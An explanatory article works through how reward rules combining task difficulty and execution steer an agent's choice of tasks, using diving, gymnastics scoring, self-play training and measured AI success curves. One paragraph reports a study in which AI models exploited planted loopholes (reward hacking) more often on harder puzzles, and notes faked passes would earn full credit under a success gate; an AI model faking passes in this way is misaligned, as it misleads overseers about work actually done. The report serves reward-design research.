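# How Combining Difficulty and Execution in a Reward Shapes Which Tasks an Agent Chooses

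## What difficulty, execution and task choice mean in a reward

Many scoring systems reward both the difficulty of a task and how well someone does it (execution). Judges score diving and gymnastics this way, and engineers who train AI models with rewards also have to decide how to combine the two. When the agent (the person or program that acts) can choose what to attempt, the score also affects that choice, so changing the formula that combines difficulty and execution can lead the same agent to choose a different task.

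Under the *Diving Competition Regulations* (2024) of World Aquatics, the sport's world federation, each judge marks a dive from 0 to 10. Officials drop the highest and lowest marks and multiply the sum of the remaining three by the dive's degree of difficulty. Suppose a diver can expect marks of 8 on a dive of difficulty 2.0 and marks of 6 on a dive of difficulty 3.0. The easier dive earns 24 × 2.0 = 48 points and the harder one 18 × 3.0 = 54, so the diver should choose the harder one. With the same diver and the same expected marks, the easier dive would win by 26 to 21 if the federation added the difficulty to the marks instead. The easier dive would also win if the federation counted difficulty only when the average mark reached 7.

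A software agent, meaning an AI model that edits and runs code on its own, can face the same kind of choice. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,400 real freelance programming tasks, with engineering jobs that range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. If an agent could pick one job from that list and every job that passed its tests earned one point, it would do best to pick the small bug. If a pass earned the job's full price and a failure earned nothing, the $32,000 job would have the higher expected reward once its chance of success exceeded 1 in 640, even if the agent were certain to complete the $50 fix.

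### Reward, policy and the success curve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the reward as a single number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's sole objective as the largest total over the long run. A policy is a mapping from the situations the agent perceives to the actions it takes. When an action brings a low reward, training may change the policy so that the agent acts differently in that situation next time. If picking a task is one of the actions, training shapes which tasks the agent picks as well as how it does them. The agent doesn't need to be told the reward rule, or to calculate from it as a diver can from a rulebook, because training shifts its policy toward tasks that have earned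 high rewards.

Difficulty is a number for how hard a task is. The number may come from a table, a judge, a declaration (a weightlifter names the weight), or the failure rate of those who have tried the task. For example, FIG's *Men's Artistic Gymnastics*, the international federation's scoring code for 2025 to 2028, has a table that values single elements from 0.1 to 1.0.

Execution means how well the agent did the task it attempted. It can be a fine-grained mark or just pass or fail. Both sports codes keep execution separate from difficulty. World Aquatics tells judges to ignore how hard a dive is when they mark it, and FIG tells execution judges to deduct the same amount for the same error on any element. If judges also gave higher execution marks for harder attempts, difficulty would count twice.

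Execution usually gets worse as difficulty rises, and the success curve describes how fast. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it for pass-or-fail software tasks as the probability that an AI succeeds, given how long the task takes a human professional. The same idea covers marks out of ten if average execution takes the place of the probability. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, proposed a simple shape for the curve in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its formula is equivalent to

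p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. With β = 1 and h at two hours, the agent succeeds on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

Predictions of an agent's choices from such a curve can go wrong for two reasons. First, the difficulty number may not match how hard a task is for that agent. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A reward proportional to human time would therefore be fifteen times as large for the longer task, at almost no extra risk to the agent. Second, the curve averages over tasks, but the agent can choose among them. METR's *Task-Completion Time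 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. An agent that could tell these groups apart in advance would do far better than its curve suggests.

Expected reward is the average reward over all possible outcomes of an attempt, weighted by their probabilities. In an experiment in *Choosing Complexity* (2026), subjects picked one of two rules and succeeded if they followed it perfectly within 60 seconds. One rule paid $5.00 for success and $1.00 for failure. Someone with chance p of success can expect 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p dollars, which is $4.00 if the chance is three in four and $2.00 if it is one in four. An agent can compare two tasks by calculating this figure for each, but the comparison is only as accurate as its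 estimate of p. A learning program can only estimate p by attempting the task many times. The human subjects had five unpaid practice tasks.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

A combination rule is the formula that turns difficulty and execution into one reward. Three simple ones recur, and each has a rough counterpart in sport:

- The additive rule sets the reward at w × difficulty + execution, where w is a weight that the designer chooses. Gymnastics adds a difficulty score to an execution score that starts at 10 and shrinks with each error.
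- The multiplicative rule sets the reward at difficulty × execution, as diving does.
- The success gate pays for difficulty only if execution reaches a set standard. In weightlifting, as NBC Olympics' *What lifts are performed in Olympic competition?* explains, the kilograms count only when at least two of three referees approve the lift.

These sports match the formulas only loosely. Gymnastics judges can refuse to credit an element after a fall, which adds a gate to the sum. A weightlifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts and keeps the best of each, so one failure lowers the result by less than the formula implies, though three failures at the same lift mean disqualification. The weight w deserves as much attention as the choice between adding and multiplying. If the diving federation added ten times the difficulty to the marks, the diver above would score 44 for the easier dive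 and 48 for the harder, and addition would favour the same dive as multiplication.

### Who chooses the task

What a combination rule does depends on who picks the task, and it is easy to run three different arrangements together.

In some cases, performers choose their own tasks. Divers hand in a signed list of their dives, normally at least 24 hours before the preliminary round, and can revise it only between sessions. Weightlifters have more freedom. They or their coaches announce the next weight and may change it twice before the lift, according to *Competition flow*, a page by the International Weightlifting Federation (IWF). The subjects of *Choosing Complexity* also chose their own tasks. When performers choose a task and fail at it, their own reward falls.

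In another arrangement, one party chooses tasks for another. Teachers do this, and so do some AI systems that train by self-play. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which one model (the proposer) writes a task, another (the solver) attempts it several times, and a checking program marks each attempt right or wrong. The share of right answers is the solve rate, s. The solver earns its reward for right answers, while a common reward for the proposer is 1 − s on tasks that the solver sometimes but not always gets right. With eight attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 7/8 for a task solved once and 1/8 for a task solved seven times.

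So the solver's failures lower the solver's reward and raise the proposer's. The same formula would make no sense as a reward for a performer, who could get the most by failing nearly every time. The two roles are easier to confuse because a single network can play both, as it does in CompassPlay's coding experiments, but they differ in which reward applies to which action.

In other cases, nobody chooses tasks during training. A trainer fixes the set of tasks and gives some more weight than others. The learner attempts every task, and the weights determine how strongly each one changes its policy. Tasks can also end up with unequal influence without anyone intending it. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that tasks with a solve rate near 0.5 give a strong training signal under a popular family of methods, which compare each attempt with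 the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate, which is 0.25 at a solve rate of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.9. So even if a trainer gives every task the same nominal weight, the learner learns mostly from tasks in the middle of the range.

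Rewarding difficulty more therefore has a different effect in each arrangement. A performer that chooses its own tasks moves to harder ones and may fail more. A proposer sets harder tasks for someone else. With a fixed task list, the tasks stay the same and only the emphasis of the learning shifts. Because the effects differ, evidence about one arrangement is weak evidence about another.

### Two failures, and what a designer might want instead

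A badly chosen rule can fail in two ways. One is that the agent chooses easy tasks over harder ones it could have done, because the extra difficulty adds too little reward to make up for the extra risk. A reward of one point per finished job has this effect on the software agent. Synchronised diving creates the same incentive on purpose. In the first two rounds, every dive is assigned a difficulty of 2.0 regardless of its real rating, so a pair gains nothing by attempting a harder one.

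The opposite failure is the reckless attempt, in which the agent takes on tasks it will probably do badly because failure lowers its reward only slightly, or because difficulty raises the reward even when execution is poor. FIG's code forbids this, saying that a gymnast "must never attempt to increase the difficulty" at the expense of execution. The need for such a rule suggests that adding difficulty and execution scores can sometimes reward reckless attempts.

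In both cases the agent does what the rule rewards, so the problem is the rule. Whether an attempt counts as reckless depends on what the designer wants.

One possible aim is to maximize the value produced. A task's worth is then its value when finished times the chance of finishing it, minus the cost of trying. A 1-in-600 chance at a $32,000 feature is worth about $53, slightly more than a certain $50, so a client who could run attempts for free should prefer it. But real clients pay for computing time, and someone has to review the failed attempts, which average 599 for each success.

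A designer may instead want the agent to learn as much as possible. A task the agent fails half the time can be ideal for that, though the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that runs a company's payroll. Designers of self-play systems often aim for tasks of this difficulty. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes an earlier system in which one model plants bugs for another to repair, and the first model's reward is highest when the second succeeds about half the time.

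But a task with an intermediate solve rate is not necessarily useful for training. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) points out that many software tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring knowledge of a field that the training material never covers. It proposes checking whether training on a task would move the model in the same direction as improving on a separate set of validation tasks. Some experimental evidence also supports this doubt. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* tested a proposer reward that peaked at a solve rate of 0.5, final accuracy fell by 2%.

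The remaining aim is to have the fewest harmful failures. It matters most where a failure does more than waste the attempt, as when a diver passes too close to the board or an agent deletes the wrong files. Difficulty can change the kind of failure as well as the number. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five AI models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with deliberate loopholes in each game, such as a hidden copy of the solution. Exploiting such loopholes is known as reward hacking, and for most models and games it became more frequent as the levels got harder. The evidence is modest, because there were only ten games for each combination of model, game and level, and the experimenters had planted the loopholes themselves. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a particular problem for the success gate, because a faked pass on a hard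 task earns the full reward for difficulty. As tasks get harder, both that reward and the tendency to fake would increase.

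## How to calculate which difficulty a rule favours

A designer who knows an agent's success curve can work out which difficulty pays that agent best under any combination rule. Write d for difficulty and q(d) for the execution the agent can expect at that difficulty. The calculation assumes that the agent picks its own task, can choose any difficulty within a range, and goes for the highest expected reward. (A proposer that sees only sampled solve rates has a different optimum.)

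Under the additive rule the expected reward is wd + q(d). One more unit of difficulty adds w to the reward, while the worse execution takes something away. As long as the loss is smaller than w, the agent does better on a harder task. If the best difficulty lies inside the range, it is therefore the point where

q′(d) = −w

Here q′(d) is the slope of the success curve. The agent should stop raising the difficulty at the point where one more unit would lower execution by exactly w units.

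Under the multiplicative rule the expected reward is d × q(d), and its slope is q(d) + d × q′(d). Setting that slope to zero and rearranging gives

−d × q′(d) / q(d) = 1

The left-hand side is the percentage by which execution falls when difficulty rises by 1%. So the agent should move to harder tasks until a 1% rise in difficulty lowers execution by 1%. For large steps, it is safer to compare ratios. The diver described earlier raises difficulty by 50% by going from 2.0 to 3.0, which would offset a loss of up to a third of the marks. The diver loses only a quarter, so the harder dive scores higher.

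The two conditions can lead to very different tasks even on the simplest curve, the straight line q = 1 − d, where difficulty runs from 0 (perfect execution) to 1 (zero execution). The sum q + wd then equals 1 + (w − 1)d. When w is 0.99, the easiest task gives the highest reward. When w is 1.01, the hardest task does, even though the agent is certain to fail it completely. When w is 1, every task gives the same reward, so no weight makes the agent prefer a task of intermediate difficulty.

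The product, d(1 − d), peaks at d = 0.5. A designer who wants harder or easier tasks can raise difficulty to a power k, making the reward d^k × q. The agent then chooses the difficulty at which a 1% rise lowers execution by k%. When q = 1 − d, this is d = k/(k + 1), which gives one third for k = ½ and two thirds for k = 2. Changing k therefore shifts the choice gradually, whereas changing w makes it jump.

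### The shape of the success curve

The sum produces a jump when execution falls in a straight line, but with other curves the agent's choice can shift gradually. Suppose execution falls slowly at first and then faster, as in q = 1 − d². The slope of this curve is −2d, so under the sum the agent picks d = w/2 and reaches the hardest task only when w reaches 2. The product d − d³ peaks at d ≈ 0.58, where execution is two thirds.

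The opposite curve, q = (1 − d)², drops steeply at first and then levels off. For this curve, the slope condition gives the worst task instead of the best. With w = 1, it gives d = 0.5, where the reward is 0.75, while the easiest and hardest tasks both have a reward of 1. A designer who uses the slope condition should therefore also check both ends of the range.

| Success curve | Best d, sum with w = 0.8 | Best d, sum with w = 1.2 | Best d, product |
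|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 − d² | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| q = 1 − d | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| q = (1 − d)² | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A plot of execution against difficulty explains the pattern. Points with the same sum lie on a straight line, and the best task is the last point on the success curve that this line touches as it moves outwards. If the curve bulges outwards, that point can be anywhere along it, but if the curve sags inwards, the point is always one of the ends. Points with the same product lie on a hyperbola, which also sags inwards, so it can touch a sagging success curve in the middle, provided the success curve sags less than the hyperbola.

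Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains agents on several rewards at once. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes it as a standard limitation that a weighted sum of those rewards misses the concave (sagging) stretches of a trade-off curve. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) found this problem with a simulated submarine that looks for treasure. Treasures farther away are worth more, but each step subtracts a point. Ten trade-offs between treasure and time are optimal, meaning that none beats another on both. Shah and Jeewa trained a learner with 11 different weightings of treasure and time. Together, the 11 weightings produced only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

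A non-linear rule does not guarantee finding the middle either. When Shah and Jeewa scored each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, the learner typically found three of the ten. A method that tracks many trade-offs at once, without weights, found nine.

Non-linear combinations of running totals also cause a technical problem. As *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out, they break the Bellman equation's assumption that rewards add up from step to step, and much of reinforcement learning relies on that equation. If a task takes many steps, the simplest solution is to calculate the product once, at the end, and give it as a single reward. The agent then has to keep a record of what it has done so far.

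### What measured curves imply for AI agents

For software agents there are measured curves to put into the formula, such as METR's p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Suppose a designer pays human time t multiplied by success. On this curve a 1% rise in t costs β(1 − p)% of the success probability. Setting that to 1 gives

p = 1 − 1/β

which is a possible success rate only if β is greater than 1. If β is 1 or less, the success rate always falls more slowly than the task length rises, and the longest task on the list pays best however unlikely the agent is to finish it. Take β = 0.8 and an agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks (h = 2). A two-hour task pays 1.0 on average (2 × 0.5), an eight-hour task 2.0 with a success rate of 25%, and a 32-hour task 3.1 with a success rate of 10%.

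The formula needs a β above 1, and real agents seem to fall short of that. A designer can calculate β from an agent's published 50% and 80% horizons (the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time), because the first divided by the second equals 4^(1/β). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which puts β between about 0.77 and 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted the curve to newer METR data for ten leading models, none more recent than early 2026. Only Gemini 3 Pro had a β above 1, and the excess was so small that the formula gives a best success rate of 0.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest β, about 0.61.

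A reward of t^k × success, where t is human time, fixes this. Expected reward is then highest on tasks the agent completes with probability 1 − k/β. For example, using the square root of human time (k = 0.5) leads an agent with β = 0.8 to tasks it completes 37.5% of the time.

Other curves fit the data about as well but imply different choices. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and task length multiplied by success rate peaks at 1.44 times the half-life, where the agent succeeds 37% of the time. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, with an extra parameter κ. Ord's curve is the special case κ = 1, and values below 1 mean that agents succeed at long tasks more often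 than a constant failure rate implies. κ was below 1 for every AI model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. On a Weibull curve, the product of task length and success rate peaks where the success rate is e^(−1/κ), which is 33% at κ = 0.9 and 19% at κ = 0.6.

Ord accepted the correction and noted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the data aren't enough to tell whether the Weibull or METR's curve is right, and that the two differ a lot for very short and very long tasks. This matters more to a reward designer than to someone who only wants the 50% horizon. Under the same product, the same agent would aim for tasks it completes 19% of the time if the Weibull is right, but for the longest task available if METR's curve is.

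Evidence is also thinnest for long tasks, and METR warns that its horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Failures on short tasks distort the slope as well. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, which under the square-root rule would raise the predicted success rate from 17% to 44%.

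An experiment by Zhao suggests that it is unsafe to extrapolate from success on short tasks to success on long ones. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic steps. In the first run, it got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to 48 steps. The longer task made the early steps harder, mostly because the model had to look things up in longer lists of numbers. The tasks were artificial, but a second model showed the same effect more strongly. A designer who plans to reward tasks according to how long they take humans should therefore measure success at the longest tasks on offer, or cap the time that counts, because the fitted curve is least informative at those lengths and the product depends on it most there.

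### Units and zero points

Difficulty scores usually depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the scale runs to 1 or to 10 and whether it starts at 0. In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on these choices (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, 2025). The statement "this task gives the agent the highest reward" is meaningful under some reward rules but not others.

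When the reward is a sum, the agent's choice depends on the unit of difficulty. On the curve q = 1 − d², a weight of 0.2 on difficulty leads the agent to choose d = 0.1, close to the easiest task. Relabelling the same tasks from 0 to 10 without changing the weight raises the effective weight to 2, and the agent chooses the hardest task. When the reward is a product, relabelling multiplies every reward by ten, so the ranking stays the same.

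Moving the zero point has the reverse effect. If the designer adds a constant c to every difficulty, the sum rises by wc for every task and the choice stays the same. The product on the straight line becomes (c + d)(1 − d), which peaks at

d = (1 − c)/2

Adding a constant c of 0.5 to the difficulty score lowers the best task's difficulty from 0.5 to 0.25, and once c reaches 1, the easiest task is best. The product depends on percentage changes in its factors, and when even the easiest task scores 1, raising that score to 1.1 is only a 10% gain.

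Adding a constant to the execution score instead favours harder tasks. If judges give every attempt an extra e for execution, the product is d(1 + e − d) and the peak moves up to d = (1 + e)/2. At e = 1 the agent picks a task with d = 1, where its own execution scores zero and its whole reward comes from the added marks.

Multiplying difficulty by execution suits a difficulty measure with a natural zero, such as human time or kilograms, because only the unit is arbitrary. A panel's rating from 1 to 10 has no natural zero, so multiplying by it makes the incentive depend on where the panel's scale starts. Adding difficulty and execution avoids that problem, but the designer has to reset their relative weight whenever the unit changes.

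People who build composite indices also choose between weighted arithmetic and weighted geometric averages. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) describes a move from arithmetic to geometric averages, with the Human Development Index as an example, and lists robustness to rescaling among the advantages. The rule d^k × q ranks tasks exactly as a geometric average does when difficulty has a weight of k/(k + 1). On the straight line, that weight is also the difficulty the agent picks.

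### Paying for the attempt or for the success

Many tasks end in a plain pass or fail, and then the word "sum" hides a decision. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and difficulty is worth wd. If the designer pays for difficulty on every attempt, the expected reward is wd + p(d), where p(d) is the chance of success. If the designer pays for difficulty only on success, it is

p(d) × (1 + wd)

which is a product of the success probability and the prize, even though the prize itself is a sum.

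Suppose the probability of success is p = 1 − d, where d is the difficulty, and the difficulty bonus has weight w = 2. If the bonus is paid on attempt, the agent chooses d = 1, where it never succeeds but collects 2 every time. If the bonus is paid only on success, the agent chooses d = 0.25, where it succeeds three times in four and earns 1.125 on average. Raising w further can't push this choice past d = 0.5, because the expected reward, (1 − d)(1 + wd), peaks at d = (1 − 1/w)/2.

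The break-even probability for two tasks is the chance of success at which the harder one has the same expected reward as the easier one. Suppose the easier task has difficulty 0.2 and a success rate of 80%, the harder one has difficulty 0.7, and w is again 2. If the difficulty bonus is given only on success, a success earns 1.4 on the easier task and 2.4 on the harder one, so the break-even probability is 0.8 × 1.4/2.4, or about 47%. If the bonus is given for any attempt, the break-even probability is 0.8 − 2 × (0.7 − 0.2), or −0.2. A negative value means the harder task has the higher expected reward even if the agent never succeeds at it.

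Some rules also pay a fixed amount for failure. With a prize B for success and a payment f for failure, the expected reward is f + p(B − f), so the chance of success multiplies only the part of the prize above f. In *Choosing Complexity*, one task paid $5.00 for success and $1.00 for failure, and a harder alternative paid $9.00 for success and $1.00 for failure. The harder task had the higher expected reward for anyone whose chance of success on it was more than half (4/8) their chance on the easier one. Without the payment for failure, this threshold would have been 56% (5/9), and with a failure payment of $4.00 it would have been 20% (1/5).

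So a consolation payment makes hard tasks more attractive even when it is the same for every task, while a penalty for failure makes them less attractive. If each failure cost $5.00, the harder task would need 71% (10/14) of the easier one's chance of success.

### Agents of different skill

One reward rule usually has to work for agents of different skill, or for the same agent as it improves. In the curve q = 1 − d/a, a stands for skill and is the difficulty at which execution reaches zero. If the reward is the product dq, the best difficulty is a/2, where execution is one half for any a. If execution means the chance of success, stronger agents choose harder tasks, but every agent chooses tasks at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

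Whenever execution depends only on the ratio of difficulty to skill, rewarding the product of difficulty and execution leads all agents to choose tasks on which they expect the same level of execution. That level is 50% for the straight line and would be 37% for Ord's curve. The exception is an agent so strong that even the hardest task on the list is easier than the one it would otherwise choose. It takes that hardest task and executes it better than the common level.

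A sum can push agents of different ability to opposite extremes. If execution falls along the same straight line, the reward is 1 + (w − 1/a)d for tasks up to the agent's limit a, so the best choice depends on whether a is larger than 1/w. With difficulties from 0 to 1 and w = 0.8, an agent with a = 1 chooses the easiest task and an agent with a = 2 chooses the hardest. A weight that suits the average agent may therefore suit no one, leaving beginners to repeat trivial tasks while experts attempt the hardest ones available. If w is above 1 and agents receive the difficulty term just for attempting a task, even the weakest agent chooses the hardest one.

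Concave curves make the split less sharp but don't remove it. With q = 1 − (d/a)² and w = 1, stronger agents choose tasks they execute less well, with expected execution of 94% at a skill of 0.5, 75% at a skill of 1 and 51% at a skill of 1.4.

The better pattern depends on the designer's aim. A constant success rate is useful for an agent in training because tasks get harder as the agent improves, without anyone adjusting the rule. It may be unwelcome once the agent is at work, because the agent would still fail just as often after years of improvement.

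### Success gates and noisy execution

The calculations so far have used average execution, which is enough for rules that add or multiply difficulty and execution. Under those rules, a guaranteed mark of 6 on a given dive earns the same average reward as an even chance of 4 or 8. This isn't true for rules that are non-linear in execution, because the reward for an average result then differs from the average reward, a general point made in *gTLO* (2022), a paper on multi-objective learning.

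Taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a convenient sum, but it can also change which task an agent chooses, which is easy to overlook. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One yields a product of 4 for certain. The other yields 2, 4, 8 or more at random and averages 6. An agent that maximises the expected product takes the gamble, but an agent that maximises the expected logarithm takes the certain 4 (its logarithm to base 2 is 2, against an average of 5/3 for the gamble). The difference is extreme with pass-or-fail tasks, where failure makes the product zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent rewarded with the logarithm would avoid every task it had any chance of failing.

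A success gate is non-linear because it gives no reward when execution falls below a standard. Suppose execution on a task of difficulty d is 1 − d, the standard is 0.7, and the reward for meeting it is d. Without noise, the agent picks d = 0.3, because any harder task would put execution below 0.7 and give no reward.

If execution varies between attempts, with normally distributed noise around 1 − d, the expected reward becomes d multiplied by the chance of passing. The best difficulty depends on how large the noise is.

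| Standard deviation of the noise | Best difficulty | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 45% |

A little noise makes the agent cautious, because choosing a slightly easier task avoids many near misses, but a lot of noise makes it bolder than it would be with none. When passing depends largely on luck, an easier task improves the odds only a little, so the agent gains more by trying for a larger reward. In the last row, its average execution is 0.66, below the standard, yet it earns more than it would from any easier task. A designer who uses a gate to prevent reckless attempts therefore needs a precise measure of execution. Averaging scores from several judges or test runs would help.

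The calculation also has to account for effort, since a performer can often try harder when the reward justifies it. *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (Izgarshev and Lukyanov, 2025) models a gate with noise in which extra effort raises the performer's score by a fixed amount. Effort helps most when the performer is close to the standard. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and effort adds 1 to the score, effort raises the chance of passing from 31% to 69% for someone half a point below the standard, but only from 93% to 99% for someone 1.5 points above it and from 1% to 7% for someone 2.5 points below it. Under a gate, the performers with the most reason to try harder are therefore the weaker ones on an easy task and the stronger ones on a hard task.

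This means that q(d) depends partly on the reward. *A robust measure of complexity* (Bronnikov and Tsakas, 2025) defines one task as more complex than another only if people are less likely to solve it at every level of reward. By that definition, many pairs of tasks can't be ranked. Greater difficulty isn't sufficient for greater complexity, because it also matters how uncertain the person is at the start. If a student has prepared much better for the harder of two exams, neither exam counts as more complex. A success curve measured under one reward can therefore be wrong under another, and a designer who doubles the weight on difficulty should measure the curve again before relying on the predicted choice.

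## Adding difficulty to execution: gymnastics after the perfect 10

Since 2006, gymnastics routines have been scored by adding an open-ended difficulty score to an execution score. The earlier system capped the credit for difficulty, so comparing scores from before and after the change gives some idea of how performers respond when a cap is removed.

Under the old rule, judges gave each routine a start value of at most 10 and deducted points for errors. A routine earned a start value of 10 if it contained all the required elements and was what Leskošek, Čuk and Bučar Pajek call "hard enough" in *Trends in E and D Scores and Their Influence on Final Results*. Harder skills raised the score only until the start value reached 10. After that, they added nothing and could still lead to deductions.

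A cap on the reward for difficulty can make an agent choose an intermediate difficulty, which a plain sum cannot do on the straight success curve q = 1 − d. On that curve, any weight above 1 on difficulty sends the agent to the hardest task, but if the designer stops rewarding difficulty above d = 0.6, the agent chooses 0.6. The drawback is that everyone good enough to reach the cap chooses that difficulty. At the 2005 men's European Championships, 22 of the 40 routines in the finals other than vault had the maximum start value of 10, as did 3 of the 16 vaults. On rings, all but one of the finalists started from 10, so execution alone separated nearly the whole field.

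With scores so compressed, a tenth of a point could decide a title. In the men's all-around final at the 2004 Olympics in Athens, judges gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine a start value of 9.9 instead of the correct 10. He finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner, Paul Hamm of the United States. FIG suspended three judges but let the result stand, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport dismissed Yang's appeal.

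The reform came two years later. Under FIG's *Code of Points* (2006) for women, one panel adds up points for the routine's content and another starts from 10 and deducts for errors. On bars, beam and floor, the content score counts the nine hardest skills plus the dismount, each worth 0.1 to 0.7. Gymnasts can also earn up to 2.5 points for covering five required groups of skills, and small bonuses for linking difficult skills. In FIG's example, ten skills worth 3.8 in total, 2.5 for the groups and 0.6 in bonuses make 6.9. One point of deductions leaves 9.0 for execution, so the total is 15.9. Only ten skills count, but FIG can raise the highest skill value whenever gymnasts invent harder skills. The highest value for men was 0.7 in 2009 and is now 1.0.

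The reform does not prevent the kind of mistake that hurt Yang, since a panel must still identify every skill correctly. Leskošek and colleagues mention another hope behind the reform, that it would stop gymnasts from sacrificing execution for difficulty, as some had in Athens. An uncapped sum is an odd way to do that, because it adds points for difficulty at levels where the old rule added none.

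### Scores after the reform

Leskošek and colleagues collected scores from the men's European Championships of 2005, 2006 and 2008 to 2011, including 3,302 from qualification rounds. The 2005 scores are only roughly comparable with the rest, because the researchers had to convert start values into difficulty scores by subtracting 4. The scale is nearly constant from 2006 onwards.

Difficulty scores rose between 2006 and 2011, while execution scores fell. Across six apparatus and two rounds, the best difficulty score fell in only two of twelve comparisons, both on rings. The best execution score fell in eleven and tied in one. Among high-bar finalists, median difficulty rose from 6.15 to 6.65 and median execution fell from 8.78 to 8.06.

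Difficulty alone does not easily explain those high-bar figures. A gymnast who gains 0.5 for difficulty and loses 0.7 for execution lowers their total when the two scores are added, yet final scores drifted down on most apparatus. Judges may have become stricter. The first drop, between 2005 and 2006, happened because FIG raised the deductions from 0.2 to 0.3 for medium errors, from 0.3 to 0.5 for large errors, and from 0.5 to 0.8 for falls. Between 2006 and 2011, the only important change that Leskošek and colleagues identify is a further rise in the fall deduction, to 1.0, but they suspect that judges also began to deduct more often or more heavily for the same errors.

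The vault scores are a rough check on that suspicion. Median vault difficulty in qualification fell from 6.6 in 2006 to 6.2 in 2011, but median execution still fell from 9.40 to 9.15, so something other than difficulty lowered the execution marks. On pommel horse, where difficulty rose slightly, median execution fell much more, from 8.21 to 7.53.

Leskošek and colleagues also quote a judge who gave a perfect execution mark at the 2003 world championships. The judge saw no errors but was tempted to deduct a tenth anyway, because a mark too far from the panel's average counts as out of range. That pressure existed before the reform, so it explains why marks were low better than it explains why they fell.

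Another answer to the puzzle is that finalists want a high average score only insofar as it helps them win a medal. A gymnast who would finish seventh with a safe routine may sensibly try one that scores worse on average but occasionally wins. The finals data fit this explanation. In 2005, finalists with harder routines also tended to execute them better, with a correlation of 0.70 between difficulty and execution. By 2011 the correlation in finals had fallen to 0.15, while in qualification it stayed near 0.5 throughout. No finalist in 2005 had a better execution score than the winner of the event, but 23% did in 2011. On parallel bars and high bar that year, five of the eight finalists had better execution scores than the winner.

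Difficulty and execution can be positively correlated across gymnasts even if adding a harder skill would lower each gymnast's execution, because better gymnasts do harder routines and do them more cleanly. Judges who mark hard routines generously would also push the correlation up. This limits what can be learned from *Execution and Difficulty Trends in Elite Gymnastics* (Diller and Robinson, 2020), which studied senior American women from 2009 to 2019. It found that difficulty tended to rise in the years before each Olympics, that execution had no clear trend, and that there was little sign of a trade-off between them. Estimating a success curve would have required following individual gymnasts as they changed their routines.

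Their more useful finding is that difficulty explained more of the final ranking on vault than on any other apparatus. Many hard vaults with mediocre execution still placed in the top half. The European men's scores suggest this happened because vaulters differed more in difficulty than in execution. In the 2011 qualification round, the middle half of the vaulters spanned 0.80 points in difficulty but only 0.39 in execution. On pommel horse, the spans were about equal, at 1.13 for difficulty and 1.24 for execution.

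As Leskošek and colleagues point out, the size of a score is a poor guide to its influence. Execution scores were still about one and a half times as large as difficulty scores in 2011, but points that every gymnast receives don't affect the ranking. A designer who adds two scores should compare how much each varies among the agents, because the one with the wider spread affects the ranking more, whatever the nominal weights.

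### How much risk a harder skill is worth

A gymnast deciding whether to replace a skill with one worth 0.4 more can do the sum directly. The harder skill pays if it adds less than 0.4 in expected deductions. If the only added danger is a fall, the tolerable extra risk is the gain divided by the fall deduction:

- With the 2006 deduction of 0.8, it is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.
- With the 2009 deduction of 1.0, it is 0.4/1.0, or 40%.

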